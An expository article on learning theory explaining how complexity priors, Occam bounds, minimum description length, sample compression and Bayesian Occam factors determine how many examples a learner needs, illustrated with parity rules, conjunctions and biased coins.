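# Complexity priors and sample efficiency: when simpler true models are learned from fewer samples

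## What do "simple model" and "fewer samples" mean?

A complexity prior weights candidate explanations before any data arrive, giving more weight to those with shorter descriptions. Sample efficiency describes how few examples a learner, usually a statistical procedure or a computer program, needs to make accurate predictions. A learner with a complexity prior can find the process behind its data from fewer examples if that process is simple compared with the rival explanations. If the process is complicated, the prior gives no such advantage and can make the learner need more examples.

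### The learning problem

In one example, every input is a string of 100 bits, and only ten of the positions matter. The label is 1 if an odd number of those ten positions hold a 1, and 0 otherwise. This is a parity rule. The learner does not know which ten positions matter. It sees some inputs with their labels and then has to label new inputs. There are about 1.7 × 10^13 ways to choose ten positions out of 100, so that many parity rules could be the true one.

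The *generator*, or target, is the true rule or probability distribution that produced the data. Here it is the parity of the ten hidden positions. A *hypothesis* is a candidate that the learner may adopt. In *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, Seldin (2026) describes learning as selection from a set of hypotheses, which may be ordered by priority to reflect earlier knowledge. The *prior* expresses that order as numbers by giving each hypothesis a weight before the learner sees any data. The weights sum to at most 1.

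The *error* of a hypothesis is the probability that it mislabels a fresh input, so it depends on how the inputs are distributed. If each of the 100 bits is a separate fair coin toss, any two different parity rules disagree on exactly half of all inputs. They disagree when the positions that belong to only one of them contain an odd number of 1s, which happens with probability 1/2. A hypothesis with nine of the ten positions right therefore has error 1/2, the same as random guessing.

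Data are *i.i.d.* (independent and identically distributed) when each example is drawn from the same fixed distribution, without influence from earlier draws. Under this assumption, the inputs a learner meets later come from the same distribution as its training examples. A training sample can still be unrepresentative. In *Understanding Machine Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) imagine an island where 70% of the papayas are tasty, but a learner happens to taste only bad ones. The probability of drawing five bad papayas in a row is 0.3^5, or about 0.24%, which is small but not zero, so no theorem can guarantee success on every possible sample.

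Learning theory therefore uses two tolerances, the largest error that still counts as success (ε) and the largest acceptable probability of failure (δ). The *sample complexity* of a learner is the number of examples it needs to reach error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is the number of examples that gives the learner at least a 95% chance of producing a hypothesis that mislabels at most 1% of new inputs.

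The usual definition requires one sample size that is enough for every generator in the class, so it can't be used to state the claim that simpler generators need fewer examples. *Introduction to Machine Learning*, a set of lecture slides by Shalev-Shwartz, uses a looser notion called non-uniform learning, where the number of examples may depend on ε, δ and the target rule. No learner can learn the class of all computable rules with a single sample size, but a learner that favours short descriptions can learn it non-uniformly.

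A problem is *realizable* if the generator is among the learner's hypotheses. The parity problem is realizable for a learner that considers every ten-position parity rule, but not for one whose rules use only nine positions. With coin-toss inputs, every one of those nine-position rules is wrong half the time. When a problem is not realizable, the learner can at most come close to its best hypothesis, which may be poor.

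### Counting short descriptions

We measure simplicity using a language, chosen before the data arrive, that describes each hypothesis as a string of bits. The language could be a programming language or a list of formula types. The *description length* of a hypothesis is the number of bits in its string, which depends on the language.

The descriptions must form a *prefix code*, meaning that no description is the beginning of another. A reader going through a stream of bits from left to right then knows where each description ends. For example, the strings 0, 10, 110 and 111 form a prefix code, but 0 and 01 do not, because after a 0 the reader cannot tell whether to stop. Any language can meet this condition by closing each description with an end marker.

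Short strings are scarce in a prefix code. The *Kraft inequality* puts a number on this: if the descriptions have lengths L1, L2, L3 and so on, then

2^(−L1) + 2^(−L2) + 2^(−L3) + … ≤ 1.

To prove this, suppose we toss a fair coin repeatedly, write down 0 or 1 each time, and stop as soon as the result is one of the descriptions. The chance of stopping at a description of L bits is 2^(−L), because all L tosses must match it and no shorter description can end the run first. We can stop at only one description, so these chances sum to at most 1. For the four strings above, the sum is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1, so no fifth string can be added to the code.

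At most 2^k hypotheses can have descriptions of k bits or fewer, because each one adds at least 2^(−k) to the sum of 2^(−length) over all hypotheses, and that sum cannot exceed 1. The limit is 1,024 hypotheses for ten bits and about a million for twenty. So no description language can make most members of a very large set simple.

In the parity problem, the true rule can be described by numbering the possible sets of ten positions and writing the true set's number in binary. There are about 1.73 × 10^13 sets, so this takes 44 bits, since 2^44 is about 1.76 × 10^13. (Listing the ten positions at seven bits each would take 70 bits, and most of the extra bits would record the order of the positions, which doesn't affect the rule.) The 44-bit figure assumes that the language already contains the family, and a few more bits are needed to indicate that a ten-position parity rule follows. An arbitrary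 rule on 100-bit inputs can in general be described only by a table with one label for each of the 2^100 inputs, which takes about 1.3 × 10^30 bits.

### The shortest program and the prior

The most general choice of language is a programming language. The *Kolmogorov complexity* K of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it and then halts. *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* (Grünwald, 2004) compares three sequences of 10,000 bits. The first is 0001 repeated 2,500 times, which a one-line loop can print. The second comes from tosses of a fair coin, and almost certainly no program for it is much shorter than a print command containing the whole sequence. The third has about four times as many 0s as 1s but no other pattern. A program can use this imbalance to shorten the sequence to about 0.72 bits per symbol, according to Shannon's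 entropy formula, or about 7,200 bits in total.

No program can compute K for every object. If an n-bit program could, we could put it inside a loop that goes through all strings, shortest first, and prints the first one whose complexity is above n + 10,000. Such a string must exist, because only finitely many programs are n + 10,000 bits or shorter, and by definition none of them can print it. But the loop adds far fewer than 10,000 bits, so the combined program would be one of them, which is a contradiction.

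Upper bounds on the length of the shortest description are still easy to get, since a compressed version of an object, together with the program that decompresses it, is a description of the object. In practice, people use such a bound or choose a narrower language in which the shortest description is computable. For example, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David suggest measuring a C++ program by the size of its gzip file.

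A *complexity prior* gives a hypothesis of description length L a weight of about 2^(−L), so each additional bit halves the weight. The Kraft inequality guarantees that these weights sum to at most 1. In the parity problem, the true rule gets a weight of 2^(−44), or about 6 × 10^(−14), reduced by a small factor for the bits that specify the family. This is far more than the 2^(−2^100) it would get from a learner that spread its weight evenly over all possible rules on 100-bit inputs.

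### Two learners that use the prior

A *minimum description length (MDL) learner* picks the hypothesis H with the shortest total code L(H) + L(D|H), where L(H) is the length of the hypothesis and L(D|H) is the length of the data D encoded with the help of H. If the labels contain no noise, a rule that fits them leaves nothing more to encode, so the learner picks the shortest rule that fits.

Suppose we have 200 labelled inputs. The true parity rule fits them and takes a little over 44 bits to describe. A table that stores all 200 examples and answers 0 to everything else also fits them, but it takes 101 bits per example, or 20,200 bits. Nobody would expect such a table to predict anything, as Kearns and Vazirani remark in the textbook chapter *Occam's Razor*. If some labels are wrong, L(D|H) includes a list of exceptions. When the parity rule misses ten of the 200 labels, for example, it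 takes about 63 bits to give the number of exceptions and identify them. The total is then about 107 bits, compared with 200 for the labels alone.

A *mixture predictor* averages the predictions of all hypotheses instead of picking one, weighting each by its prior times the probability it gave to the data so far. With noise-free labels, that probability is 1 for a rule that has fitted every example and 0 for a rule that has failed once, so the weights of the surviving rules are proportional to their priors. If three rules survive, with descriptions of 5, 7 and 7 bits, their weights are 1/32, 1/128 and 1/128, and the shortest has two thirds of the total. If the two longer rules predict 1 and the shortest predicts 0, the mixture gives the label 1 a probability of one third, whereas an MDL learner would predict 0.

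The mixture is the older idea. To predict how a long sequence of symbols continues, Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, based the prior probability of a sequence on the length of the inputs that make a universal Turing machine (an idealised computer that can run any program) produce it. Rissanen (1978), in *Modeling by Shortest Data Description*, brought description length into ordinary statistics with a method that chooses the model that lets one write an observed time series in the fewest digits. According to Gács and Vitányi (2011), in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, Rissanen traced the method to Solomonoff's work. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1987), in *Occam's razor*, made the link to ε and δ by proving that any fast procedure for finding a nearly shortest hypothesis consistent with the observations is also an efficient learner in the sense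 Leslie Valiant defined in 1984.

### Three ways to learn faster

People may mean different things when they call one learner faster than another. Often they mean that it needs fewer examples to reach a given error, which is to say that it has lower sample complexity. They may instead mean that it makes fewer mistakes in total when it must predict every label before seeing it, starting with the first example. Or they may mean that it settles on the true rule earlier and keeps it, even if it can never be sure that the rule is correct.

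In the parity problem with coin-toss inputs, every wrong parity rule errs half the time. A learner that considers only parity rules therefore gets its error below 1%, finds the true rule and stops making mistakes at the same point.

These measures diverge when the inputs are distributed differently. Suppose 999 in 1,000 inputs are all zeros and the rest are strings of coin tosses. Every parity rule labels the all-zeros input 0, so even a wrong rule has an error of only 0.05%, and the learner meets a target of ε = 0.1% before it has seen any data. The all-zeros inputs cause no mistakes and give no information about the ten positions. On average, the learner therefore makes as many mistakes in total as it did with pure coin tosses, but over a thousand times as many examples, and it needs about a thousand times as many examples to identify the rule.

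A learner can also do almost perfectly on the other two measures and never identify the generator. Suppose the generator is the parity rule with the label reversed for a single 100-bit input. This exception adds about 100 bits to the description and affects one input in 2^100. A learner that holds the plain parity rule has an error below 10^(−30) and will almost certainly never make a mistake, but it has not found the generator. An MDL learner would also keep the plain rule, because it is shorter and fits every example the learner is ever likely to see.

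## Why does a short true rule need fewer examples?

A description language can express only a few rules briefly, so a short true rule has few rivals of the same length or shorter. Each example has some chance of ruling out each wrong rule, and it takes fewer examples to rule out a few wrong rules than many. The *Occam bound* quantifies this argument by limiting the error of a rule that fits all the data in terms of the length of its description and the number of examples.

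### The proof for noise-free labels

Suppose the examples are i.i.d., all labels are correct, and the descriptions form a prefix code, so the Kraft inequality holds. The true rule has a description of L bits. An MDL learner sees n examples and returns the shortest rule that fits them all.

A single rule with error above ε, chosen before the data arrive, labels a random input correctly with probability below 1 − ε. Since the examples are independent, it fits all n of them with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn). For ε = 0.05 and n = 100, the first bound is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%.

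So a single bad rule rarely survives 100 examples. But the learner searches through many rules, and out of a million with error just above 5%, about 5,900 would survive on average. We need to limit the chance that *any* bad rule survives. We can do this with the *union bound*, the fact that the chance of at least one of several events happening is at most the sum of their separate chances, whether or not the events are independent.

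With infinitely many rules, that sum would be infinite if we held all of them to the same standard. The proof therefore allows long rules a larger error. For a rule h with a description of |h| bits, we set the threshold

ε_h = (|h| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n.

If a rule h has an error above ε_h, the chance that it still fits all n examples is at most e^(−n ε_h), which equals δ × 2^(−|h|). Over all rules, these chances sum to at most δ, because the 2^(−|h|) terms sum to at most 1 by the Kraft inequality. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule h that fits the sample has an error of at most ε_h.

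The true rule fits the sample, so the shortest fitting rule has at most L bits. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error is therefore at most

(L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n.

*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) states and proves the theorem in this form. It holds for every distribution of inputs, and the learner does not need to know L. Anyone can also compute the threshold for the rule the learner returned. For example, if a 25-bit rule fits 647 examples, its error is at most 3.4% with 99% confidence, whatever the true rule is.

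The proof depends on fixing the description lengths before the data arrive. It gives no guarantee if someone looks at the data first and then designs a language in which a rule that fits them is short.

### From the bound to a number of examples

Setting the bound equal to ε and solving for n gives a sufficient sample size:

n ≥ (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

For a 40-bit rule with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the numerator is 27.7 + 4.6 = 32.3, so 647 examples are enough. Using 0.95^n instead of the slightly larger e^(−0.05n) reduces this to 631. Each additional bit adds about 14 examples. Cutting the failure probability from 1% to 0.1% adds only 46, while halving ε doubles the total.

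A learner with no preference for short rules gives every possible function the same prior weight. With 20-bit inputs, there are 1,048,576 inputs and 2^1,048,576 possible functions. After any sample, half of the functions that still fit give an unseen input one label and half give it the other, so the learner knows only the labels it has seen and must guess the rest at random. In a small example from Seldin, the learner predicts from a student's ID number whether the student was born on an even or an odd day. If the learner allows every possible mapping and sees a random sample no larger than half the student body, its expected error is at least 1/4.

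The coin-tossing learner's error is half the probability of meeting an unseen input. If all inputs are equally likely, it must see 90% of them to get its error down to 5%. The unseen share after n draws is about e^(−n/1,048,576), which falls to 10% when n is 1,048,576 × ln 10, or about 2.4 million. This is more than two draws per input because many draws are repeats. The learner needs this many draws even if the true function has a 40-bit description, in which case the MDL learner needs at most 647.

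### Other priors and broader languages

The proof uses the numbers 2^(−|h|) only through the fact that they sum to at most 1. Any prior has that property, so we can replace L ln 2 by ln(1/π), where π is the prior mass of the true rule:

n ≥ (ln(1/π) + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

The learner must now return the fitting rule with the most prior mass. For M rules with equal weight, ln(1/π) is ln M. A complexity prior with π = 2^(−L) gives the earlier formula. The general form is hardly more general, though, because any prior can serve as a description language. As Yang and colleagues explain, we can give each rule a code of log2(1/π) bits, rounded up, and the Kraft inequality still holds. This raises the question, discussed in a later section, of whether simplicity helps in any way beyond giving the true rule more prior mass.

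Seldin uses a prior of this kind for decision trees. A tree of depth d uses d yes/no questions to sort each input into one of 2^d leaves, so there are 2^(2^d) ways to label the leaves. Seldin gives depth d a total weight of 2^(−(d+1)) and divides it equally among those labellings. A tree of depth 3 takes 12 bits, 8 for the labelling and 4 for the depth, and about 260 noise-free examples are enough to learn it to 5% error. A tree of depth 10 takes 1,035 bits, and the bound on the number of examples rises to about 14,400.

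Yang and colleagues show that using a broad language instead of a narrow one causes only a limited increase in the number of examples needed, provided that training and test examples come from the same distribution. Suppose that every rule in the narrow language has a description in the broad one that is at most C times as long. The rule that the narrow-language learner returns fits the data, so the broad-language learner can choose it too. The broad-language learner's choice is therefore at most C times as long, and the length term in the bound grows by at most that factor, however many other rules the broad language can express. With C = 2, a 40-bit rule becomes an 80-bit rule and the sufficient sample rises from 647 to about 1,200.

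The same holds if we just count the rules in a class. Making the class a million times larger adds only 20 bits, or about 280 examples at ε = 0.05. But these results compare upper bounds on the number of examples needed. They also don't imply that both learners choose the same rule, and two rules that agree on the training distribution may disagree elsewhere, which a later section covers.

Aaronson (2011) argues in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that a theorem of this type comes surprisingly close to a mathematical justification of Occam's razor, to the extent that the razor is about shorter descriptions. The theorem does not apply when a philosopher calls a theory simple because it assumes that few kinds of things exist.

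### Noisy labels

If some labels are wrong, even the true rule fails on some examples, so the learner has to compare error rates instead of discarding a rule at its first mistake. Suppose noise flips 10% of the labels and a rival rule disagrees with the labels 15% of the time. In 100 examples, the true rule makes 10 mistakes on average, give or take 3, and the rival makes 15, give or take 3.6, so the rival will quite often look better.

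*Hoeffding's inequality* limits this kind of bad luck. For a rule fixed in advance, the observed error rate in n examples falls short of the real one by more than t with probability at most e^(−2nt²). Seldin allots each rule h a share π(h)δ of the permitted failure probability and solves for t. The shares add up to at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ every rule satisfies

error(h) ≤ observed error(h) + √((ln(1/π(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

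Because of the square root, a 40-bit rule needs about 6,500 examples to bring the last term down to 0.05, ten times the noise-free figure. That count only covers the risk that a bad rule looks good by chance, and the true rule may also look worse than it is. If a learner picks the rule with the smallest sum of observed error and penalty, and we split δ evenly between the two kinds of failure, it needs about 13,000 examples to come within 5 percentage points of the true rule's error rate. A shorter rule still needs fewer examples, since the number required grows roughly in proportion to L, but that number now also grows as 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

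### How loose the bound can be

The ten-position parity rule on 100-bit inputs takes 44 bits to describe, and the noise-free bound gives about 700 examples. Far fewer are enough if each input bit is a fair coin toss, because a wrong parity rule then agrees with each example with probability only 1/2. The expected number of wrong candidates that fit all n examples is at most 1.73 × 10^13 × 2^(−n). This is 0.008 for n = 51, so 51 examples are enough to identify the rule exactly with more than 99% confidence.

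Most of the difference between 700 and 51 arises because the bound allows for wrong rules whose error is barely above 5%, while every wrong parity rule errs half the time. Setting ε = 0.5 in the formula gives about 70 examples. Using the exact survival probability, 2^(−n), instead of e^(−n/2) reduces this to 51.

But the bound has to cover every distribution of inputs, and for some of them it is close to the number of examples needed. Suppose that 88% of inputs are all zeros, which every parity rule labels correctly, and 12% are coin tosses. A wrong rule then has an error of 6%, which still exceeds ε = 0.05. A learner that returns a parity rule must therefore find the true one, and only the coin-toss inputs help it do so. It needs at least 44 of them, because 43 labels can take only 2^43 patterns, about half the number of candidate rules. Collecting 44 coin-toss inputs takes about 370 draws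 on average. No learner of this type can do better, so 700 is too high by less than a factor of two.

### Why two upper bounds cannot rank two learners

Comparing two learners' Occam bounds doesn't reliably show which one needs fewer examples. In the parity problem, the language that lists the ten positions one by one takes 70 bits for every rule instead of 44, which raises the bound from about 700 examples to about 1,060. But within each language, all the parity rules have equal length. If the two learners break ties in the same way, they return the same rule on every possible sample, so they need exactly the same number of examples.

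An upper bound is a number of examples that is enough, but the learner may need far fewer. To show that learner A needs fewer examples than learner B, we need an upper bound for A and a *lower bound* for B, meaning a number of examples that B cannot do without. (Seldin makes the same point about comparing the errors of two prediction rules.) The comparison between 647 and 2.4 million is valid because the coin-tossing learner needs 2.4 million draws. Its Occam bound is about 14.5 million, six times as many as it needs.

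If someone picks a function on 20-bit inputs completely at random, the labels of unseen inputs are independent coin tosses, and no learner, including the MDL learner, can predict them better than chance. At most 2^40 of the 2^1,048,576 functions have descriptions of 40 bits or fewer, so for nearly all functions a preference for short rules doesn't reduce the number of examples needed.

The *VC dimension* of a class of rules is the largest number d of inputs that the rules can label in all 2^d possible ways. Ehrenfeucht and colleagues proved that any learner for the class needs more than (d − 1)/(32ε) examples for some rule and some distribution of inputs, a lower bound that Li, Tromp and Vitányi recount in *Sharpening Occam's Razor*.

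Consider conjunctions, which are rules such as "bit 3 is 1 and bit 7 is 0", over inputs of 10,000 bits. Their VC dimension is at least 10,000. To prove this, take 10,000 inputs, each with a single 0 in a different position. A conjunction that requires a 1 in certain positions gives the label 0 to exactly those inputs whose 0 is in one of these positions, so conjunctions can produce any labelling of the inputs. At ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, every learner therefore needs more than 6,200 examples for some conjunctions. A conjunction with only three conditions takes 55 bits to describe, 14 for the number of conditions and 41 to say which they are. At the same ε and δ, the MDL learner needs at most 855 examples for it, whatever the distribution of inputs. Since this upper bound is below the lower bound for the class, the short rules provably need fewer examples than the hardest ones.

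### Longer rules and a sharper count

Finding the shortest fitting rule can take an impractical amount of computing time, so the theorem in Blumer and colleagues' 1987 paper *Occam's razor* also covers learners that return a somewhat longer rule. In the version that Li and colleagues quote, the rule may have up to s^β × n^α bits, where s is the length of the true rule and α is below 1. Such a rule still compresses the n labels when n is large.

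A learner allowed to choose a rule longer than the true one may need many more examples. If the true rule has 40 bits and the learner's rule may have 40√n bits, where n is the number of examples, the bound rises from 647 examples to about 308,000. As α, the exponent on n, approaches 1, the bound grows without limit. The textbook chapter *Occam's razor* by Kearns and Vazirani connects this to the intuition that a hypothesis nearly as long as the data should predict very little.

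Li and colleagues sharpen the theorem by counting fewer rules. Because the true rule is fixed, though unknown, the union bound only has to cover the rules the learner might return when that rule is the true one. They replace the length of the learner's rule with its Kolmogorov complexity given the true rule, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs the learner's rule from the true rule as input.

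A standard algorithm for conjunctions shows how many examples this can save. It starts with every possible condition and deletes those that some positive example violates, so it never deletes a condition of the true rule. If the inputs have 100 bits and the true conjunction mentions 90 of them, only the other ten positions are in doubt. Each can end up required to be 1, required to be 0, or free, so there are 3^10 = 59,049 possible results (plus the starting point, if no positive example turns up). This gives a bound of about 310 examples, compared with about 2,290 for the same algorithm when all 3^100 conjunctions are counted.

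Their other application is DNA sequencing, which they model as learning a string of 3 billion letters from random fragments of 500 letters. Laboratories commonly do this by repeatedly merging the fragments with the largest overlap. Li and colleagues assume that the merged string is at most about twice as long as the true one. Given the true string, they can describe the merged string by the positions of a limited number of fragments and how these fit together. This lowers the bound by a factor of about 7.

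In both cases the algorithm stays the same and only our knowledge of it improves. Li and colleagues also conclude that the standard algorithm for conjunctions often needs fewer examples than David Haussler's more elaborate one, which was designed for short conjunctions. They base this on comparing an improved upper bound for the standard algorithm with the old upper bound for Haussler's. They give no lower bound for Haussler's algorithm, so the ranking remains unproved.

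### Does learning require compression?

The Occam bound shows that a learner that compresses its data will predict well. Raymond Board and Leonard Pitt proved a partial converse in 1990, showing that for many classes of rules, any efficient learner can be turned into a compressor.

The construction treats the sample as the entire set of possible inputs. Suppose we have a million labelled inputs of 100 bits each. We draw examples at random from this collection, pass them to the learner, and ask for an error of at most one in a thousand. The learner usually returns a rule that is wrong on at most 1,000 of the million inputs. We then attach those inputs to the rule as a list of exceptions, which takes about 100,000 bits. The corrected rule reproduces all one million labels. It is also short, because a fast learner doesn't run long enough to write a long rule.

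Board and Pitt's construction works only if a rule with a list of exceptions still belongs to the class, as it does for decision trees, Boolean formulas, Boolean circuits and computer programs in general. In their construction, the complexity of the compressed rule could grow as the permitted failure probability δ shrank, which the original definition by Blumer and colleagues does not allow. *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms* (Keinath-Esmail, 2023) removed this dependence, so the converse now applies to the original definition.

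Li and colleagues weakened the other condition by showing that it is enough for the class to contain the majority vote of any three of its rules. This covers threshold circuits, a simple model of neural networks that does not allow exception lists in the required form. Some reasonable classes still meet neither condition.

A learner can also compress its data. In a *sample compression scheme*, it keeps a few of its examples, perhaps with some extra bits, from which someone else can reconstruct a rule that fits the entire sample. Suppose the true rule labels points in the plane positive if they lie inside a certain rectangle with horizontal and vertical sides. The learner keeps the leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest positive points. The smallest such rectangle containing these points fits every example.

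There are infinitely many such rectangles, so no language can give all of them descriptions of bounded length. The Occam argument still works because, once we fix which four examples the learner keeps, the remaining ones are an independent test of the reconstructed rectangle. We then take the union bound over the ways to choose at most four of the n examples. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, about 540 examples are enough.

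*Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, a survey by Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (October 2026), puts these results into a common framework. Learning and compression exploit the same regularities, because a pattern that helps to predict data makes some outcomes more likely than others, and likely outcomes can be given shorter codes. For yes/no rules, the two are equivalent in the sense that a class is learnable exactly when it has a sample compression scheme of bounded size. The survey is mainly about how much of this connection remains when the learner and the compressor both have to run quickly. The answers there are less complete, and many depend on unproved assumptions about which problems are hard to compute.

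Learning a class of VC dimension d takes on the order of d/ε examples at a fixed confidence. When the survey appeared, though, the best known compression scheme for an arbitrary class, by Shay Moran and Amir Yehudayoff, kept a number of examples that grows exponentially with d. In November 2026, Cai, Gupta and colleagues proved in *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* that keeping on the order of d² log² d examples is enough for any class. A system of AI agents found the proof autonomously. Most of the new scheme's stored examples serve only to pick out a limited set of candidate rules. On the order of d log d labelled examples then set the weights for a vote among those candidates, and the outcome of the vote fits the whole sample.

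The reconstructed rule is a vote, so it may lie outside the original class. Chernikov (2026), in *Proper sample compression schemes for VC classes*, showed that every class also has a scheme that always returns one of its own rules, but that scheme's size is again exponential in d. Sally Floyd and Manfred Warmuth conjectured in 1995 that a number of examples proportional to d is always enough, and the question is still open.

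## How many examples does a simple truth need to beat its rivals?

The bounds so far count the examples needed for every bad rule to make at least one mistake. This approach doesn't work for hypotheses that only assign probabilities. A fair coin can produce any sequence of tosses, so even 100 heads in a row don't contradict the hypothesis that the coin is fair. The learner has to compare hypotheses by how probable each one makes the data, and a complexity prior gives the shorter hypothesis a higher probability before any data are seen.

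### The head start and the overtaking time

By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a hypothesis A after seeing data D is P(D|A) × P(A) / P(D). If we divide this by the same expression for a rival B, the term P(D) cancels:

P(A|D) / P(B|D) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(D|A) / P(D|B)].

The odds of A over B after the data (*posterior odds*) are the odds before the data (*prior odds*) times the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the data under A divided by its probability under B. Under a complexity prior, the prior odds are 2^(L_B − L_A), so they double for each bit that A is shorter than B.

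Suppose A is true and B is ten bits longer, so B's prior probability is 1/1,024 of A's. B's posterior probability can match A's only if the likelihood ratio P(D|B)/P(D|A) reaches 1,024. The average of this ratio over data that A generates is at most 1, because weighting each ratio by P(D|A) leaves just the sum of P(D|B). Since the ratio is never negative, it reaches 1,024 with probability at most 1/1,024. By Ville's inequality, the same bound holds for the chance that B's posterior probability ever matches A's, however long the data run.

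Now suppose B is ten bits shorter than the truth. The data must then refute it, and the speed depends on how different the two hypotheses are. The average of ln(P(x|A)/P(x|B)) over examples x that A generates is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* of B from A. It measures the evidence that an average example gives for the truth, in nats (1 bit is 0.693 nats). A head start of b bits is worth b ln 2 nats, so the truth draws level after about

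n ≈ b ln 2 / KL

examples.

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and the rival hypothesis, that the coin is fair, has a description ten bits shorter. Each head adds ln(0.6/0.5) = 0.182 nats in favour of the true hypothesis and each tail subtracts 0.223, for an average gain of 0.020 nats per toss. The ten-bit difference gives the rival a head start of 6.93 nats, so the true hypothesis needs about 344 tosses to catch up.

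This is an average, and individual runs vary widely. After 344 tosses, the accumulated evidence has a standard deviation of 3.7 nats, more than half the head start, and the biased coin is ahead in only about half of runs. It takes about 800 tosses for the biased coin to be ahead with 95% probability.

The same ten bits matter far less in the parity problem. Even if noise flips 10% of the labels, an average example gives 0.88 nats of evidence against a wrong parity rule, because the wrong rule and the true one give different labels on half of all inputs. About eight examples would cancel a rival's ten-bit advantage.

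The formula depends on the truth's length only relative to its rival's. A 1,000-bit truth can overtake a 990-bit rival in eight examples if their predictions are very different, while a 30-bit truth needs about 69,000 examples to overtake a 20-bit rival that differs from it by only 0.0001 nats per example. A rival that takes this long to overtake predicts almost as well as the truth, so the delay does little harm. A learner that predicts with the shorter rival until the truth overtakes it loses about b ln 2 nats in total on average, whatever the KL divergence.

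The formula also assumes a single rival. With 1.7 × 10^13 wrong parity rules, a few will fit a noisy sample much better than average. When noise flips 10% of the labels, the chance that a particular wrong rule fits n examples at least as well as the truth is at most 0.8^n. Multiplying by the number of rules shows that the expected number of such rivals is below 0.01 after 158 examples, compared with 51 without noise.

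### The Occam factor

The alternative to a simple hypothesis is often a family of hypotheses with an adjustable parameter. To compare a fair coin with a coin of unknown bias, we need the probability of the data under the whole family. This probability, called the *evidence* or marginal likelihood, is the average of the likelihood over all values of the bias, weighted by a prior over those values.

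If every bias between 0 and 1 is equally plausible beforehand, then every number of heads in 100 tosses, from 0 to 100, has the same probability, 1/101 or 0.99%. A fair coin gives exactly 50 heads with probability 7.96%. Seeing 50 heads therefore favors the fair coin over an unknown bias by about 8 to 1, even if the two hypotheses start with equal prior odds and we ignore their description lengths.

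The unknown-bias family includes the fair coin, so it can fit any data at least as well. It falls behind because it spreads its probability over many data sets that did not occur. In *It's all in your head*, a review for physicists, Fowlie (2026) factors the evidence for a family into the likelihood at the best-fitting parameter values and the *Occam factor*, which is the evidence divided by that likelihood. In the coin example, the best-fitting bias is 1/2, so the family and the fair coin fit equally well, and the Occam factor of 0.12 accounts for the entire difference in evidence.

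With 60 heads, the best-fitting bias makes the sequence 7.5 times as probable as the fair coin does. The Occam factor is again about 0.12, so the product is 0.91. This comparison therefore still slightly favours the fair coin, though many statistical tests would count 60 heads in 100 tosses as evidence of bias.

More tosses separate the two cases at very different rates:

| Tosses | Odds for the fair coin if 50% are heads | Odds for an unknown bias if 60% are heads |
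|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 to 1 | 0.9 to 1 |
| 200 | 11 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| 400 | 16 to 1 | 190 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 25 to 1 | 22 million to 1 |
| 10,000 | 80 to 1 | about 10^85 to 1 |

If the coin is fair, its lead grows only in proportion to √n, because the family spreads its probability over n + 1 possible numbers of heads while the fair coin concentrates its own on about √n numbers around the middle. The middle column slightly overstates the typical lead, since a fair coin rarely gives exactly 50% heads. With 55 heads in 100 tosses, the lead is 5 to 1. If the true bias is 0.6, the odds against the fair coin grow exponentially, at 0.020 nats per toss apart from a slowly growing correction.

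It takes about 365 tosses with 60% heads to reach odds of 100 to 1 against a fair coin, but about 15,700 tosses with 50% heads to reach 100 to 1 in its favour. Evidence for a true simple hypothesis builds up more slowly than evidence against a false one, because the rival family always contains biases so close to 1/2 that the data cannot yet rule them out.

The evidence can also be computed sequentially, as the probability of the first observation, times that of the second given the first, and so on. A flexible family makes vague predictions until the data have settled its parameters, and the Occam factor is the accumulated penalty for that vagueness. Fowlie works this out for a falling object, an example that the statistician Harold Jeffreys discussed. One law says that distance depends on time through a linear and a quadratic term, and its rival adds a cubic term. Four measurements favor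 the quadratic law by about 120 to 1, contributing successive factors of 1.2, 2.9, 18 and about 2. The third contributes most because the first two roughly determine the quadratic law's two parameters, so that law predicts the third sharply, while the cubic law still has a free parameter.

The size of the Occam factor depends on the prior over the parameters. Fowlie's figure of 120 comes from a prior under which the cubic coefficient could easily be as large as 50 m/s³. If the prior limits it to values far below 1 m/s³, the two laws make nearly the same predictions and the data favour neither. Similarly, if the family only allows coin biases between 0.45 and 0.55, then 50 heads in 100 tosses favour the fair coin by only 1.2 to 1. Fowlie advises asking what physical effect the extra term represents. Someone modelling a fluttering sheet of paper should expect a larger cubic term than someone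 looking for a slow change in the strength of gravity.

Dorothy Wrinch and Jeffreys built a preference for simplicity into the prior in 1921. Since the Occam factor appears even with equal prior odds, some Bayesians see no need for such a preference. Radford Neal argued in 1996 that Occam's razor, to the extent that it is valid, applies automatically. But the Occam factor acts only on families whose parameters a learner averages over. It gives no reason to prefer one fully specified hypothesis to another, such as a coin with bias exactly 0.5 to one with bias exactly 0.6. Any initial preference between them has to come from the prior odds.

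### The cost of a parameter

The √n in the coin example generalises to families with any number of parameters. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, gives the argument for *regular* models, in which different parameter values always give different distributions and the fit worsens quadratically in every direction away from the best values. After n examples, the data cannot distinguish parameter values closer together than about 1/√n. The share of the prior within that distance of the best fit is then about n^(−1/2) for one parameter and n^(−d/2) for d parameters. Taking logarithms gives

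−ln(evidence) ≈ −ln(best likelihood) + (d/2) ln n.

Gideon Schwarz's *Bayesian information criterion* (BIC), published in 1978, is based on this approximation and selects the family with the smallest right-hand side. It needs no explicit prior over the parameters, because the prior affects only terms that stay bounded as n grows. Those terms can still matter when there are few examples, as they did for the narrow range of biases.

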